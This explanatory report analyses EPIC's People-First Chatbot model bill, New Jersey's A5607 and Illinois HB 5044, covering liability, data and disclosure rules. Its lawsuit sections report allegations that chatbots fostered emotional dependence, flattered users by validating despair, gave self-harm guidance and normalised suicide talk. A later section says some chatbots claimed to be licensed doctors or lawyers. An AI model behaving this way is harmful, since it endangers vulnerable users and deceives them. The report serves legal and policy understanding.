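# EPIC's People-First Chatbot Bill and New Jersey Assembly Bill A5607

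## The organisations behind the bill and the legal ideas it uses

On 20 October 2026 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group in Washington, D.C., announced that a New Jersey Assembly committee had voted the day before to advance a bill based on EPIC's People-First Chatbot Bill. Assembly Bill A5607 would make companies that offer AI chatbots liable in court for injuries to their users and restrict what they may do with people's conversations. EPIC wrote the model bill with the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay. Legislators in several other states and a member of the US House of Representatives have also introduced versions of it.

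A5607 is not yet law. Assembly members Cody Miller, Marisa Sweeney and Joe Danielsen introduced it on 5 October, and after the committee vote it went to the Assembly Appropriations Committee. It was still there on 17 November, when the latest news report on it was published (Giella, 2026, *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*). The committee can approve the bill as written, amend it or take no action. If the committee advances the bill, it must pass the full Assembly and the Senate before Governor Mikie Sherrill can sign or veto it.

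### Three groups and a draft with blanks in it

EPIC, founded in 1994, works on privacy and free expression through research, lobbying and lawsuits. The Consumer Federation of America (CFA) works on issues including insurance, housing and product safety, and its members include state and local consumer groups, consumer agencies and cooperatives. Fairplay campaigns on children and technology, and is particularly worried that chatbots take the place of a child's relationships with parents, teachers and friends. Each group supplied one author: Kara Williams, counsel at EPIC; Ben Winters, who directs CFA's work on AI and privacy; and Brendan Bouffard, a staff attorney at Fairplay.

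A model bill is a draft law that an outside group writes for legislators to adapt. It has no legal force. A legislator can fill in the local details, change whatever colleagues will not accept and introduce the result under a bill number. The January text of *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026) has square brackets wherever a state has to make a choice. States must choose which official should write the detailed rules and whether companies need a parent's consent for users under 13 or for all users under 18. Other brackets leave room for the state's own standard for wiretap warrants and its list of licensed professions.

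Winters, Williams and Bouffard took wording from enacted laws and pending bills where they could. They also drafted with litigation in mind, because industry groups had been suing to block other technology-safety laws on constitutional grounds. The cover pages give all three authors' e-mail addresses and offer help with tailoring the bill. The June text of the *People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026) extends this offer to policymakers at the local, federal and international levels. As a result, a bill "based on" the model may differ from it a good deal, and a legislator may start from either of the two texts.

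According to EPIC's *Advocates Target AI Chatbot Privacy Concerns With 'People-First' Model* (2025), the groups had already shared the draft with lawmakers in several states when they released it on 9 December 2025. Fairplay later counted seven states where legislators had introduced it in 2026.

### The lawsuits the authors cite

The explanation given for the People-First Chatbot Bill cites "recent lawsuits" and links to an announcement of 6 November 2025. In it, Tech Justice Law Project (2025) and the Social Media Victims Law Center, which both bring cases against technology companies, announced seven suits in California state courts against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Four of the suits concern people who died by suicide: Zane Shamblin, 23, Amaurie Lacey, 17, Joshua Enneking, 26, and Joe Ceccanti, 48. The plaintiffs in the other three, Jacob Irwin, Hannah Madden and Allan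 Brooks, are alive. According to Fortune (2025), the central claim is that ChatGPT drove people to suicide and harmful delusions even when they had no earlier mental health problems.

All seven people first used ChatGPT for ordinary tasks such as schoolwork, recipes or writing. The plaintiffs allege that the design of GPT-4o, the AI model then behind ChatGPT, made the seven dependent on it, because it remembered earlier conversations, imitated human empathy and agreed with whatever they felt. They also allege that OpenAI compressed months of safety testing into one week to release GPT-4o before a Google product, and that OpenAI could have interrupted dangerous conversations but chose not to. Only one of the seven was a minor, which helps to explain the early decision to make the bill cover users of every age when many other proposals covered only children.

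Two earlier cases involve teenagers. ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides* describes Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI, in which she alleges that a chatbot answered her son's talk of suicide in a way that appeared to normalise or even encourage it. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in the San Francisco court on 26 August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sue over the death of their 16-year-old son Adam. They allege that over several months ChatGPT validated his despair and gave him increasingly specific guidance on self-harm.

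OpenAI contests these allegations. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI answered in the Raine case that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had described suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it, and that ChatGPT did not cause his death.

Judges have so far ruled mostly on whether and where such cases may go ahead, and none of the rulings described here decides whether a chatbot caused anyone's death. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, refused to dismiss claims against Character.AI and Google. TruLaw's *AI Suicide Lawsuit*, a law firm's page for prospective clients, summarises the ruling. At that stage a judge takes the plaintiff's account as true and asks only whether the law would allow a claim on those facts. Another federal judge, Richard Seeborg,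 declined to dismiss or pause a suit alleging that ChatGPT played a part in a man's killing of his mother and himself. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* reports that the question was whether the case overlapped too much with ones in state court. The Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy's order of 3 February on coordinating the California suits, covers Raine and at least four of the seven November cases.

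The litigation kept growing while New Jersey considered its bill. On 14 October 2026, five days before the committee vote, the attorneys general of eight states, including Arizona and West Virginia, announced separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) noted in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight suits share the same lawyers and long identical passages. They also counted five new private complaints.

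In written testimony to the New Jersey committee, which Giella quotes, EPIC described harms beyond the suicide cases: sexual exploitation, financial scams, damage to reputations, violence against others and unhealthy emotional attachment. It also said that one third of adults had used chatbots.

### Advertising, and the laws that already apply

The other main complaint in the January text concerns targeted advertising from chat logs, which it describes as something Meta "has already started doing". The claim is sound. Meta (2025) announced that from 16 December 2025 it would use people's interactions with its AI features to personalise the content and advertisements they see on its platforms. It said that more than a billion people a month were using Meta AI, and that users could still adjust what they saw through its advertising preferences and other controls. Naidu (2025), in *Instagram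 begins use of AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, recorded that Instagram's privacy policy changed on that date. Whether the practice is harmful is a matter of judgement. The People-First Chatbot Bill treats it as harmful and forbids it.

Between the November lawsuits and the December draft, EPIC also published a guide for law enforcers, *How Existing Laws Apply to AI Chatbots for Kids and Teens* (2025). Its central sentence is "There is no AI exemption in the law." Williams and other EPIC staff wrote it with Samuel Levine and Stephanie Nguyen, both formerly of the Federal Trade Commission, and Erie Meyer, formerly of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. CFA and Fairplay did not co-write it.

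The guide describes the statutes that officials can already use. A company that misleads the public about its chatbot's safety or abilities may be breaking the general laws against unfair and deceptive practices. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act governs the collection of young children's data and requires a parent's consent. Some state privacy laws restrict targeted advertising to minors and the sale of their data. A few newer state laws deal with AI in mental health care or with companion chatbots, which are designed for or capable of a continuing social or emotional relationship with the user.

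In this guide, EPIC tells regulators that existing law already reaches chatbots and that they need not wait for legislators, so an opponent of the model bill could cite it to argue that another statute is unnecessary. According to the January text, the bill "complements existing authorities" and gives enforcers one more tool. The bill also addresses two matters that the guide leaves open. The guide is written for public officials and covers only harms to minors, so it offers little to an injured adult who wants to bring their own lawsuit. It also does not settle whether a chatbot counts as a product, which much of an injured person's case may depend on. Still, the suits that the attorneys general filed in October 2026 show that officials were willing to act under the laws they had.

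### The January launch

The three groups formally presented the bill on 22 January 2026. EPIC's *Broad, Diverse Coalition Backs New People-First Model Chatbot Bill* (2026) reports more than 70 endorsing organisations. The list printed with the January text has about that many names, including a few individuals, such as the law professors Zephyr Teachout and Angela Campbell. Vermont state representative Monique Priestley had already introduced a version of the bill, and EPIC called on other state legislatures to do the same.

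The list is deliberately varied. It includes National Nurses United, the National Farmers Union, Oxfam America, the National Consumers League and a chamber of commerce for small businesses in South Carolina. Many of the signatories are child-safety groups, several of them founded by bereaved parents. Many others work against trafficking and sexual exploitation, including the Coalition Against Trafficking in Women and Shared Hope International. Two religious ministries also signed, as did UltraViolet Action, a women's rights group, and the Alliance for Secure AI, which works on AI safety. No company that makes a major chatbot is on the list.

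Endorsers gave different reasons for supporting the People-First Chatbot Bill. Dani Pinter of the National Center on Sexual Exploitation singled out the regular notice that a chatbot is not human. Cheryl McCormick Brown of ParentsSOS, whose daughter McKenna died at 16, compared chatbots with social media, which she said lawmakers had left almost unregulated while children died. Alix Fraser of Issue One, a group concerned with the health of American democracy, objected to companies rushing addictive and deceptive products to market. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI argued that clear liability rules would also help companies, because they would know what they could be held liable for. This was a supporter's prediction, and the companies had not said it themselves. The June text lists the same endorsers, although some of the provisions had changed by then.

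The groups were also competing with other drafts. In their announcement, they complained of "so many weak and unproductive chatbot proposals". Common Sense Media, a children's media group, had for example joined OpenAI in backing a California ballot initiative to protect users under 18. A lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* said legislatures were coming to agree that chatbots needed more rules, but not on what the rules should be.

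### What a faulty charger has to do with it

The authors write that "chatbots are products, not people," and compare a harmful chatbot to a charger that starts a fire. This comparison helps explain the legal terms on which the bill depends.

The owner could sue the manufacturer for negligence, which is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. The owner would have to show what the manufacturer did wrong, such as skipping a heat test or ignoring complaints from earlier buyers. The proof tends to be in the company's own files. If the company was careful, the owner can lose even though the kitchen burned.

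Product liability law holds makers and sellers responsible for injuries caused by defective products. Much of it imposes strict liability, which does not depend on whether the defendant was careless. If a charger injures its owner, for example, the case is about whether the design was unsafe or the packaging lacked a warning it should have had. The manufacturer can be liable even if the owner bought the charger from a shop and never dealt with the manufacturer.

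Plaintiffs in the chatbot cases claim both strict liability and negligence. The first four of the seven counts in the Raines' complaint are strict liability for defective design, strict liability for failure to warn, negligent design and negligent failure to warn. For strict liability, they argue that ChatGPT did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). Strict liability is particularly attractive in these cases because the workings of an AI model can be opaque even to the people who built it, as the law-firm blog Product Law Perspective points out. This makes it hard to identify the careless decision that led to a given conversation.

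But only someone injured by a product can bring a strict product liability claim. AI companies generally describe their chatbots as services, platforms or tools, and courts have not settled whether chatbots are products. The model bill would settle the question by declaring that they are. It would also make a chatbot provider liable for injuries to users even if the provider took all reasonable care. The term "chatbot provider" covers anyone who creates or distributes a chatbot or otherwise makes one available.

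Under strict liability, a plaintiff would still have to prove causation. The owner of the burnt kitchen has to show that the charger started the fire, and a bereaved family would have to show that the chatbot caused the death. OpenAI disputes causation in the Raine case, and it could still use that defence under strict liability.

Two more terms concern breaches of the bill's rules on data and disclosure, which may not injure anyone. Suppose a statute requires every charger to carry a heat warning. If only the attorney general can enforce it, a buyer whose charger has no warning can only complain and wait for the attorney general to act. A private right of action lets the buyer sue. But the charger may never have caught fire, which makes it hard to put a figure on the buyer's loss. Statutory damages address this by setting a sum that a successful plaintiff may receive without proving a loss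 of that size.

The same difficulty comes up when a company uses someone's conversations to choose advertisements. The person might lose almost no money, and few lawyers would take the case. Under the January text, a court may award $5,000 for each violation of the data rules, or the actual loss if that is greater, plus legal fees. If 1,000 users each sued over one violation and won, the awards would total $5 million. The risk of paying that much gives a company a reason to obey the rules even when no single user could show much harm.

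## The model bill's rules on data, disclosure and safety

Section 7 of the January text makes providers liable for injuries. The other seven sections mostly cover what providers must do before anyone is hurt. They limit what a provider may do with conversations and require certain notices and regular risk assessments. The scope of these rules depends on the definitions of "chatbot" and "chatbot provider" at the start of the bill.

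### Which chatbots, and whose

Winters and colleagues define a chatbot as any "artificial intelligence, algorithmic, or automated system" that generates text, audio, images or video in a way that simulates conversation. This definition covers ChatGPT and Character.AI, as well as homework tutors, apps for practising conversation in Spanish, and airline website assistants that rebook cancelled flights. It applies regardless of what the chatbot is for, how many people use it or whether its makers intended it as a companion. The words "algorithmic, or automated" may also cover older customer-service bots that choose replies from a script, although a company could argue that such a bot does not "generate" anything.

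Many other bills are narrower. Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbot Definitional Approaches* (2026) compares pending bills. One group it describes, which includes bills in New York, California and Virginia, excludes customer service, research and efficiency tools, and internal business use. Another covers only chatbots that a developer designed or marketed to simulate a personal or emotional relationship.

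CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, objected to the broad definition in Maryland's SB 827, a Senate bill based on the model bill. Phone companies use chatbots to answer customers around the clock and route their calls. Writing for CTIA in *Opposition to Maryland SB 827*, Lestock (2026) complained that the bill would treat these tools like chatbots that imitate affection. CTIA wanted a law limited to chatbots that simulate emotion or companionship in inappropriate ways.

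EPIC answered this kind of argument in its comments on a different Maryland bill, H.B. 952, which covered only companion chatbots. EPIC (2026) warned that chatbots keep spreading into unexpected settings, so a narrow definition would soon fail to cover the harms they cause. Yet EPIC's attached amendments kept an exemption for bots that a business uses only for customer service, so it was evidently willing to accept that exemption in a bill about companion chatbots.

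The broad definition is easier to defend for the privacy rules than for the risk assessments. Someone who describes a rash to a pharmacy's chatbot has as much reason to want privacy as someone who describes it to ChatGPT. But under the January text, even a parcel-tracking bot would need a monthly assessment of the risk that it harms its users. The attorney general could write lighter rules for such tools, though the bill doesn't require this.

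The term "chatbot provider" is just as broad, and one chatbot can have several providers. If a pharmacy chain buys a chatbot from a software firm and puts it on its website, both are providers, because the firm created the chatbot and the pharmacy makes it available. If the firm built the chatbot on an AI model from OpenAI or Google, it is less certain whether the model's developer is also a provider. The bill defines a "model" separately, as the system underlying a chatbot, so the developer could argue that it created only the model. The bill sets no minimum size for providers, so a student who puts a homemade chatbot online has the same duties as Google.

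### What counts as consent

Several of the data rules depend on affirmative consent. The provider must ask for it in a separate notice, written in plain language, available in every language in which it offers the chatbot, and accessible to people with disabilities. The option to refuse must be at least as prominent as the option to agree, and refusing must not take more steps than agreeing. Accepting general terms of use, closing a pop-up, or continuing to use the chatbot does not count as consent, nor does agreeing because of a misleading statement or a "dark pattern", which is an interface that undermines the user's ability to choose freely.

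Lestock objected that Maryland already had a general privacy law, then five months old, with its own definitions and consent requirements. Companies had just paid to comply with it and would have to build a separate system for chatbots. The same problem could arise in any state with a general privacy law. EPIC (2026), in its testimony to the Maryland legislature, presented the overlap as an advantage because the bill would extend existing protections to what people tell chatbots.

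### From a sleepless night to a sleeping-pill advertisement

Suppose a state has enacted the January text. Ruth, who is 41, writes to a chatbot at three in the morning. She has slept badly for two weeks and is afraid of losing her job, and she wants to know what might help.

Under the model bill, a user's message to a chatbot is input data. The message and the chatbot's reply together make up her chat log. The provider may also hold other personal data, which is any information it can reasonably link to the user or her phone. This includes conclusions the provider has drawn about her, but not data from which it has properly removed her identity.

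The chatbot can use Ruth's message to answer her. If the provider also runs a shopping site and knows that she has been buying a lot of wine, it may not use this to shape the answer unless doing so is necessary for something she has expressly asked for and she has given affirmative consent. If she asks the chatbot to look for patterns in her fitness watch data, the provider can use the data once she consents. Clicking yes to a general offer of "more personal answers" would probably not be enough, because she would not have asked for anything in particular.

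Ruth's earlier messages are input data, so this rule allows the chatbot to keep using them. The rule is more likely to apply to a stored conclusion, such as a note that Ruth worries about work, because the definition of personal data includes inferences. It therefore has a limited effect on a chatbot's memory, although Winters and colleagues want the limits on personal data to make "manipulative companion-like features" harder to build, and the people who sued OpenAI in November 2025 complained that GPT-4o remembered their earlier conversations.

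Suppose a maker of sleeping pills offers to pay the provider to reach people who cannot sleep. Even with Ruth's consent, the provider may not process her chat log to decide whether to show her an advertisement, which product to advertise or how to present it. It also could not match an advertisement to the message she has just typed, even if it did not keep the message afterward. The ban applies wherever the advertisement appears, so a company like Meta could not use her chat to choose which advertisements she sees on Instagram.

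EPIC gave Maryland legislators a similar example of a teenager who tells a chatbot about her disordered eating and then sees an advertisement for a weight-loss drug or a fad diet. Winters (2026), in *Testimony of the Consumer Federation of America*, argued that people have no power over this use of their data without such a law. Winters noted that Meta and OpenAI had both announced advertising in and around their chatbots after saying they would not.

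The provider could still show Ruth the sleeping-pill advertisement by showing it to every user, or by choosing it from her purchases or browsing history, because the advertising rule covers only chat logs. The rule on outside personal data might apply if the advertisement appeared inside the chatbot's answer, but it would be hard to apply to a banner on another website. The definition of an advertisement also requires some payment or other exchange between the provider and the advertiser, so a provider that used Ruth's messages to sell her its own premium subscription would probably not be advertising in this sense.

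The January text also bans profiling users beyond what is necessary for an express request. Profiling means processing data to classify someone's personality and behaviour. The provider could not, for example, label Ruth "anxious, awake at night, responds to reassurance" or use that label to keep her talking. If she asked what her messages suggested about her habits, the provider could tell her. It could also look for signs that she was in danger, because the definition of profiling excludes processing for user safety.

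The provider also may not sell Ruth's chat log to a data broker, and a sale includes any exchange for something of value. The provider can still pass the log to a contractor that processes it on the provider's behalf, or to another company if Ruth directs it to and gives affirmative consent. The ban covers only chat logs, so it doesn't apply to a list of people who bought earplugs.

### Training, and Ruth's son

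The provider needs Ruth's affirmative consent to train an AI model on her messages. If she refuses, the provider may not charge her more, give her a worse version or turn her away. A discount for users who agree would also be a problem, because users who refuse would pay more.

"Training" here means using input data to adjust an AI model, but not testing for risks or making changes to fix them. A provider could therefore study conversations like Ruth's, without asking, to find out whether its chatbot gives dangerous advice about pills. This seems sensible, although a company could be tempted to call ordinary improvements safety work. The model bill also does not address how companies collected the books, websites and other material used to build their AI models, a practice EPIC complained about in Maryland.

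Ruth's son is 15 and uses the same chatbot for homework. The provider may not train on his messages, even with his mother's permission. He needs her permission to use the chatbot only if the state has set the age for parental consent at 18 rather than 13. Below the chosen age, a parent must agree before the provider processes the user's chat log or personal data. "Processing" includes storing and analysing data, so a chatbot cannot answer a question without it. In a state that chose 18, Ruth's son would need her consent to ask about algebra, and a teenager his age would need a parent's consent to ask what to do about a violent parent.

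These rules apply when the provider knows, or should know from objective circumstances, that a user is too young. They do not require anyone to show identification, but a provider that ignored a user's repeated references to ninth-grade homework would be taking a risk, so some companies might decide to check everyone's age. The training ban protects users "under 18" and the consent rule protects users "over 18". Read literally, this leaves out people who are exactly 18, which is almost certainly unintended.

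### Keeping chats, copying them and handing them to the police

The provider may keep Ruth's chat log for 10 years, or longer if a law requires it. During that time she can ask for a copy in a format that both people and computers can read, and the provider may not penalise her for asking. She cannot make the provider delete the log sooner. The federal version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *People-First Chatbot Act* (2026), adds a right to deletion.

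Every provider must also have a written data security program that suits the amount and kind of data it holds. The January text requires the provider to publish the program on its website. This lets outsiders see whether a company has made serious plans, but the details could also help an attacker. The federal version avoids this problem by requiring only a published summary.

Under the model bill, state and local authorities could not compel a provider to produce Ruth's chat logs or input data without a wiretap warrant that meets the state's own standard. An ordinary search warrant requires probable cause. For a wiretap warrant, federal law also requires police to show that normal investigative methods have failed, would probably fail or would be too dangerous, and it limits wiretaps to listed crimes. The model bill would thus protect a stored chatbot conversation much as the law protects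 a live telephone call.

According to the list of highlights at the front of the bill, this rule prevents companies from giving police access to chats without the proper warrant. The clause itself is narrower, because it restrains only the government, and only when the government compels disclosure. A provider could still hand over Ruth's messages voluntarily, whether to report a threat of violence or because an officer asked informally. The clause has no exception for an attorney general who is investigating the provider and might need the chat logs to prove that it misused them.

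### Posing as a doctor, and the hourly reminder

Section 3 prohibits a provider from using "any term, letter, or phrase" that implies that the chatbot's answers come from a licensed professional, are endorsed by one, or are equivalent to professional advice. The rule covers doctors, lawyers, accountants, financial planners and any other licensed professions a state adds. It applies to the chatbot's answers, advertising and the design of the app.

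The chatbot can still tell Ruth about caffeine, regular bedtimes and the side effects of common sleeping pills, but it cannot call itself "Dr Sleep" or present its answer as a medical opinion. Winters told Maryland legislators that people were talking to chatbots that explicitly claimed to be licensed health care providers or lawyers, and that California and Illinois had already banned this in separate laws. The model bill would also treat a breach as a violation of the state's licensing, consumer protection and false advertising laws.

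The rule covers even true claims, although the highlights refer to chatbots that "falsely represent" that they can give qualified advice. Its ban on implying a professional's endorsement would seem to stop a hospital from telling patients that a physician checks its chatbot's answers. The same section forbids any claim that a user's chats are confidential. This makes sense for a chatbot that poses as a therapist, because users might otherwise assume that doctor-patient confidentiality applies. But it would also stop a company that had made its chats unreadable to outsiders from advertising this. In its amendments to H.B. 952, EPIC used more careful wording that covered only false claims of a legal duty of confidentiality.

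A provider must also tell users clearly that they are talking to a chatbot and not a human. Ruth would see this notice before the chatbot's first reply, every hour after that, and whenever she asked whether it was a real person. The notice must be in the language she is using, accessible to people with disabilities, and in type at least as large as the largest text on the screen. Winters and colleagues do not specify whether the hour means an hour of continuous use, and a rule about type size does little to help someone talking to a chatbot through a speaker. The attorney general's rules would have to settle these details.

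The notice would help people who are confused about what they are talking to. Its value is less obvious for the users in the best-known lawsuits, because a person can know that a chatbot is software and still come to depend on it. Many of those users began by using ChatGPT for schoolwork or recipes.

### Risks for the attorney general to define

Section 4 of the January text requires a provider to assess its chatbot every month for risks of harm to users and to publish information about the chatbot on its website. The provider must also mitigate risks, but only as the attorney general's rules require.

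The model bill leaves almost all of the substance to the attorney general's rules. These would describe the risks that providers must look for, the metrics they must use, the steps they must take to reduce the risks and the kinds of information they must publish. One attorney general might require tests of how a chatbot responds to someone planning suicide, while another might concentrate on financial scams. The January text sets no deadline for the rules, and until they exist, providers must assess their chatbots without an official method. The attorney general must also write a template for the notices and adjust the damages for inflation each year, and may make any other rules necessary to carry out the law.

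EPIC sees this freedom as a strength because the attorney general could cover new harms as the technology changed, without waiting for the legislature. Winters argued for official safety rules on the grounds that OpenAI had followed its own inconsistently and left known dangers unaddressed. These are reasonable arguments for having a regulator, but the attorney general's freedom also means that nobody voting on the January text can know how much safety it would require. A vigorous attorney general could make Section 4 the most demanding part of the law, while one with few technical staff might barely use it.

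Section 6 also keeps the rest of the law in force if a court strikes down one part. It leaves other legal rights, claims and defences intact, so Ruth could still sue under a state's existing consumer protection law.

### Who can sue, and for how much

The attorney general, a district attorney or a municipality can sue a provider for breaking any part of the law. They can ask a court to stop the violation, award damages or restitution to residents, impose civil penalties and award them their legal costs. The People-First Chatbot Bill does not set an amount for the civil penalties.

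Users have a narrower right to sue, which covers the data rules in Section 2 and the disclosure rules in Section 3 but not the risk assessments in Section 4. If a provider never assessed its chatbot, Ruth would have to rely on a public official to act, unless the chatbot had injured her and she could sue under Section 7. The bill also gives her no claim against a police department that obtained her chats without a wiretap warrant, because officials and users can sue only chatbot providers.

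The award of $5,000 for each violation applies only to the data rules. For the disclosure rules, a court may award $5,000 in total, however many violations there were, or the actual loss if that is greater. Suppose the provider used Ruth's chats to choose 20 advertisements and failed to show her 20 hourly notices. If the court counted each advertisement as a violation, she could receive $100,000 for the advertisements but only $5,000 for the notices.

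Without the cap, an app that failed to show its notices for a month because of a simple technical fault might owe a single heavy user hundreds of thousands of dollars. The data rules have no such cap, and Winters and colleagues do not define what counts as a single violation. A court might count each advertisement, each message the provider processed, or the whole practice as one violation, so Ruth's award could vary enormously.

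A court may add punitive damages for "reckless and knowing" violations, though a defendant might argue that the word "and" means recklessness alone is not enough. Ruth could also ask for an order to stop the practice. Lestock warned Maryland senators that a broad private right to sue would invite class actions that enriched lawyers and did little for consumers. But without a private right to sue, only public officials could enforce the rules.

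Under Section 8, any violation of the data or disclosure rules also "constitutes an injury in fact to a user". Winters and colleagues do not explain this provision, but its likely purpose is to help people sue when they have lost no money.

A federal court can hear a case only if the plaintiff has an "injury in fact", meaning a concrete, personal harm that has happened or is about to happen. Many privacy claims have failed this test. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit-reporting company had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list that included suspected terrorists and drug traffickers. The Supreme Court held that 1,853 of them could sue for damages over the errors because the company had sent misleading reports about them to outside businesses. The others could not, because the false label had stayed in the company's files. Congress had given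 them a right to sue, but the Court held that a breach of a statute was not enough on its own.

Ruth could face the same obstacle if a provider kept her chats for 11 years and never showed them to anyone. The declaration in Section 8 would not remove that obstacle in federal court, since a state legislature has no more power than Congress to change the constitutional test. She might have a better chance of meeting that test if the provider had sold the chats, because courts have long treated the disclosure of private matters as a real harm.

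The sentence is likely to matter more in state courts, which the federal test does not bind. Each state has its own rules on who may sue, and some give more weight to the legislature's view of what counts as an injury. Section 8 allows only a user "injured by a violation" to sue, so Ruth could also use the declaration to rebut a provider's argument that she was not injured. Companies often move cases from state to federal court when they can. If the federal court then finds no injury in fact, it normally has to send the case back to state court, where Ruth could continue it.

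### What changed in June

The June text keeps the broad definitions, the advertising ban, the training rules and the enforcement system. Winters and colleagues rewrote most of Section 4 and changed several data rules.

| Subject | January text | June text |
|---|---|---|
| Profiling | Restricts classifying a user's personality and behaviour | Restricts emotional profiling: inferring a user's emotional characteristics or vulnerabilities |
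| Keeping chat logs | Up to 10 years | Up to 5 years |
| What users can obtain | Their chat logs | Their chat logs and personal data |
| Risk assessment | Monthly, for risks described in the attorney general's rules | No set interval; covers covered harms, emotional dependence and compulsive usage |
| Publication | Monthly, about the chatbot | At least quarterly, about the risk assessment |
| Reducing risks | Providers must mitigate risks to all users as the rules require | No general duty; providers must disable risky features for users under 18 |

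Winters and colleagues do not give their reasons for these changes. The concern about dependence dates back at least to EPIC's January announcement, in which Bouffard warned about chatbots designed "for addiction and unhealthy emotional attachment". In July, Fairplay said that the federal version would require companies to design their products to reduce suicide, compulsive use and emotional dependence. Fairplay's description fits the aim of the new Section 4 well enough, but it does not explain why Winters and colleagues dropped the old one.

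The narrower rule on profiling makes ordinary personalisation easier. Under the January text, a note that Ruth prefers short answers might have counted as classifying her behaviour. The June text does not restrict such notes, but it still restricts a label like "lonely and anxious". It no longer covers labels like "easily persuaded" or "spends more after midnight", unless a court regards them as emotional vulnerabilities. The provider could not use her chats to target advertisements in either case, but it might use such a label to decide when to offer her a paid upgrade.

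The new definition is also broader in one way, because inferring an emotional characteristic is now enough to meet it. A chatbot that detects that Ruth sounds upset and answers more gently might be making such an inference. The provider would then have to argue that the inference was part of fulfilling her request or protecting her safety. The highlights describe a limit on emotional profiles made "without consent", but the rule depends on an express request and does not mention consent.

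Halving the retention period means that thieves, or lawyers in a future dispute, will find fewer old conversations. New Jersey's bill generally sets the limit at two years, as Giella reported. A shorter period can also destroy useful evidence. Many states give children extra time to sue, often until some years after they turn 18, and by then a provider may have had to delete what a chatbot told them at 12. The model bill also has no exception for users who want to keep their chats, so Ruth would have to download hers before the five years were up.

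The right to obtain personal data would let Ruth see what the provider had concluded about her, as well as what she had typed. Publishing quarterly instead of monthly means less work for providers, especially small ones, but a dangerous change to a chatbot could go unreported for up to two months longer. The June text also no longer requires the assessment to be done monthly. A provider could hardly stop assessing altogether, because it needs something to publish each quarter, but the attorney general would have to set any stricter schedule.

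The largest change is that the bill now names the harms a provider must look for. A "covered harm" is the user's death, a suicide attempt or a psychiatric emergency that leads to urgent medical treatment. "Compulsive usage" is persistent, repetitive use that significantly affects a major part of life, such as sleep, work or seeing other people. "Emotional dependence" is a pattern of behaviour or statements indicating that the user relies on the chatbot as a primary source of emotional support or social connection. Examples include distress at the thought of losing access to it.

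An attorney general can no longer leave suicide out of the assessment, and a provider can start preparing before the detailed rules exist. The tradeoff is that the required assessment omits many of the harms that EPIC itself describes to legislators, such as financial scams and damage to someone's reputation. It also omits violence against another person, because the definition covers only harm that the user suffers.

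*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), by the technology policy think tank ITIF, criticises chatbot bills in general for defining harm vaguely and treating heavy use as an addiction. The criticism does not fit "covered harm", which consists of events that hospitals and coroners record. It applies better to the other two terms. A programmer who gets twice as much done by using a chatbot all day has a persistent habit that significantly affects work, and the definition does not require the effect to be bad. A student might be distressed to lose access the night before a deadline. In March, EPIC itself called "social needs" too vague a term for H.B. 952. The examples in the June text make "emotional dependence" more concrete than that, but much of its meaning still depends on the attorney general's metrics.

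The June text also requires a provider that knows or should know a user is under 18 to disable any design feature or setting that creates an unreasonable risk of a covered harm, emotional dependence or compulsive usage. The attorney general must write rules that prohibit such features. Winters and colleagues do not name any, but likely candidates include unprompted messages and pleas for the user not to leave. This gives Ruth's son more definite protection than he had in January. It also gives companies another reason to find out which users are minors, and ITIF objects to chatbot bills that rely on age verification.

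Ruth loses some protection under the June text. The January text would have let the attorney general require providers to reduce risks for all users. Under the June text, a provider must measure the risk that its chatbot makes adults dependent or suicidal and publish information about the result, but Section 4 does not require it to do anything more for them. Six of the seven people in the November 2025 lawsuits were adults, and the introduction to the June text still includes a promise to protect users of all ages. A narrower duty may be easier to enforce and to defend in court, and the January duty would have had little effect if the attorney general did not act. Even so, the change substantially weakens protection for adults, whom the bill was deliberately written to cover.

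Section 4 did not change the right to sue. If a provider left a prohibited feature on for Ruth's son, only a public official could sue over the breach. Ruth could sue on his behalf under Section 7, but only if the chatbot had injured him.

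## Illinois HB 5044 and the rule that chatbots are products

Someone injured by a chatbot would sue under Section 7 of the People-First Chatbot Bill, which Winters and colleagues did not change when they revised other parts of the bill in June. Under this section, every provider has a duty to ensure that using its chatbot "does not cause injury". The provider is liable for "any injury it caused a user" through the chatbot, even if it took all reasonable care, and even if it had no contract with the user and did not distribute the chatbot to them directly. The section also classifies chatbots as products "for the purposes of product liability actions."

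This duty is unusually strict because, under Section 7, a provider breaches it whenever the use of its chatbot causes an injury. By contrast, a driver who hits someone while driving carefully has usually not breached their duty. The words about contracts matter because many people use a chatbot on another company's website and have no dealings with the company that built it.

### A bill with almost nothing else in it

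Illinois House Bill 5044 contains very little beyond the rule that chatbots are products, so it is a good test of how that rule would work. Representative Jennifer Gong-Gershowitz, a Democrat from Glenview, introduced it on 10 February 2026. According to EPIC (2026), it is based on the liability section of the model bill. The bill, titled the *Chatbot Provider Liability Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), contains no advertising ban and requires no hourly notice or risk assessment. Its definitions of a chatbot, a provider and a user are nearly identical to the model bill's.

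The wording differs from Section 7 in a few ways. The sentence about products applies only "for purposes of this Act", so it might not help someone who brought an ordinary product liability claim. It also treats chatbots as products "for the purpose of strict liability as other product liability actions", which seems to be missing a word or two.

HB 5044 also includes an express right to sue over injuries. The model bill leaves this implicit, because its section on private lawsuits covers only the data and disclosure rules. Under HB 5044, a harmed user could sue in state or federal court for actual damages, an injunction and reasonable attorney's fees. The bill provides no statutory damages and does not mention punitive damages or enforcement by the attorney general. It gives the right to sue to "a user who is harmed", so if the user has died, the family would probably have to rely on the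 state's Wrongful Death Act, which allows suits over deaths when the person could have sued had they survived.

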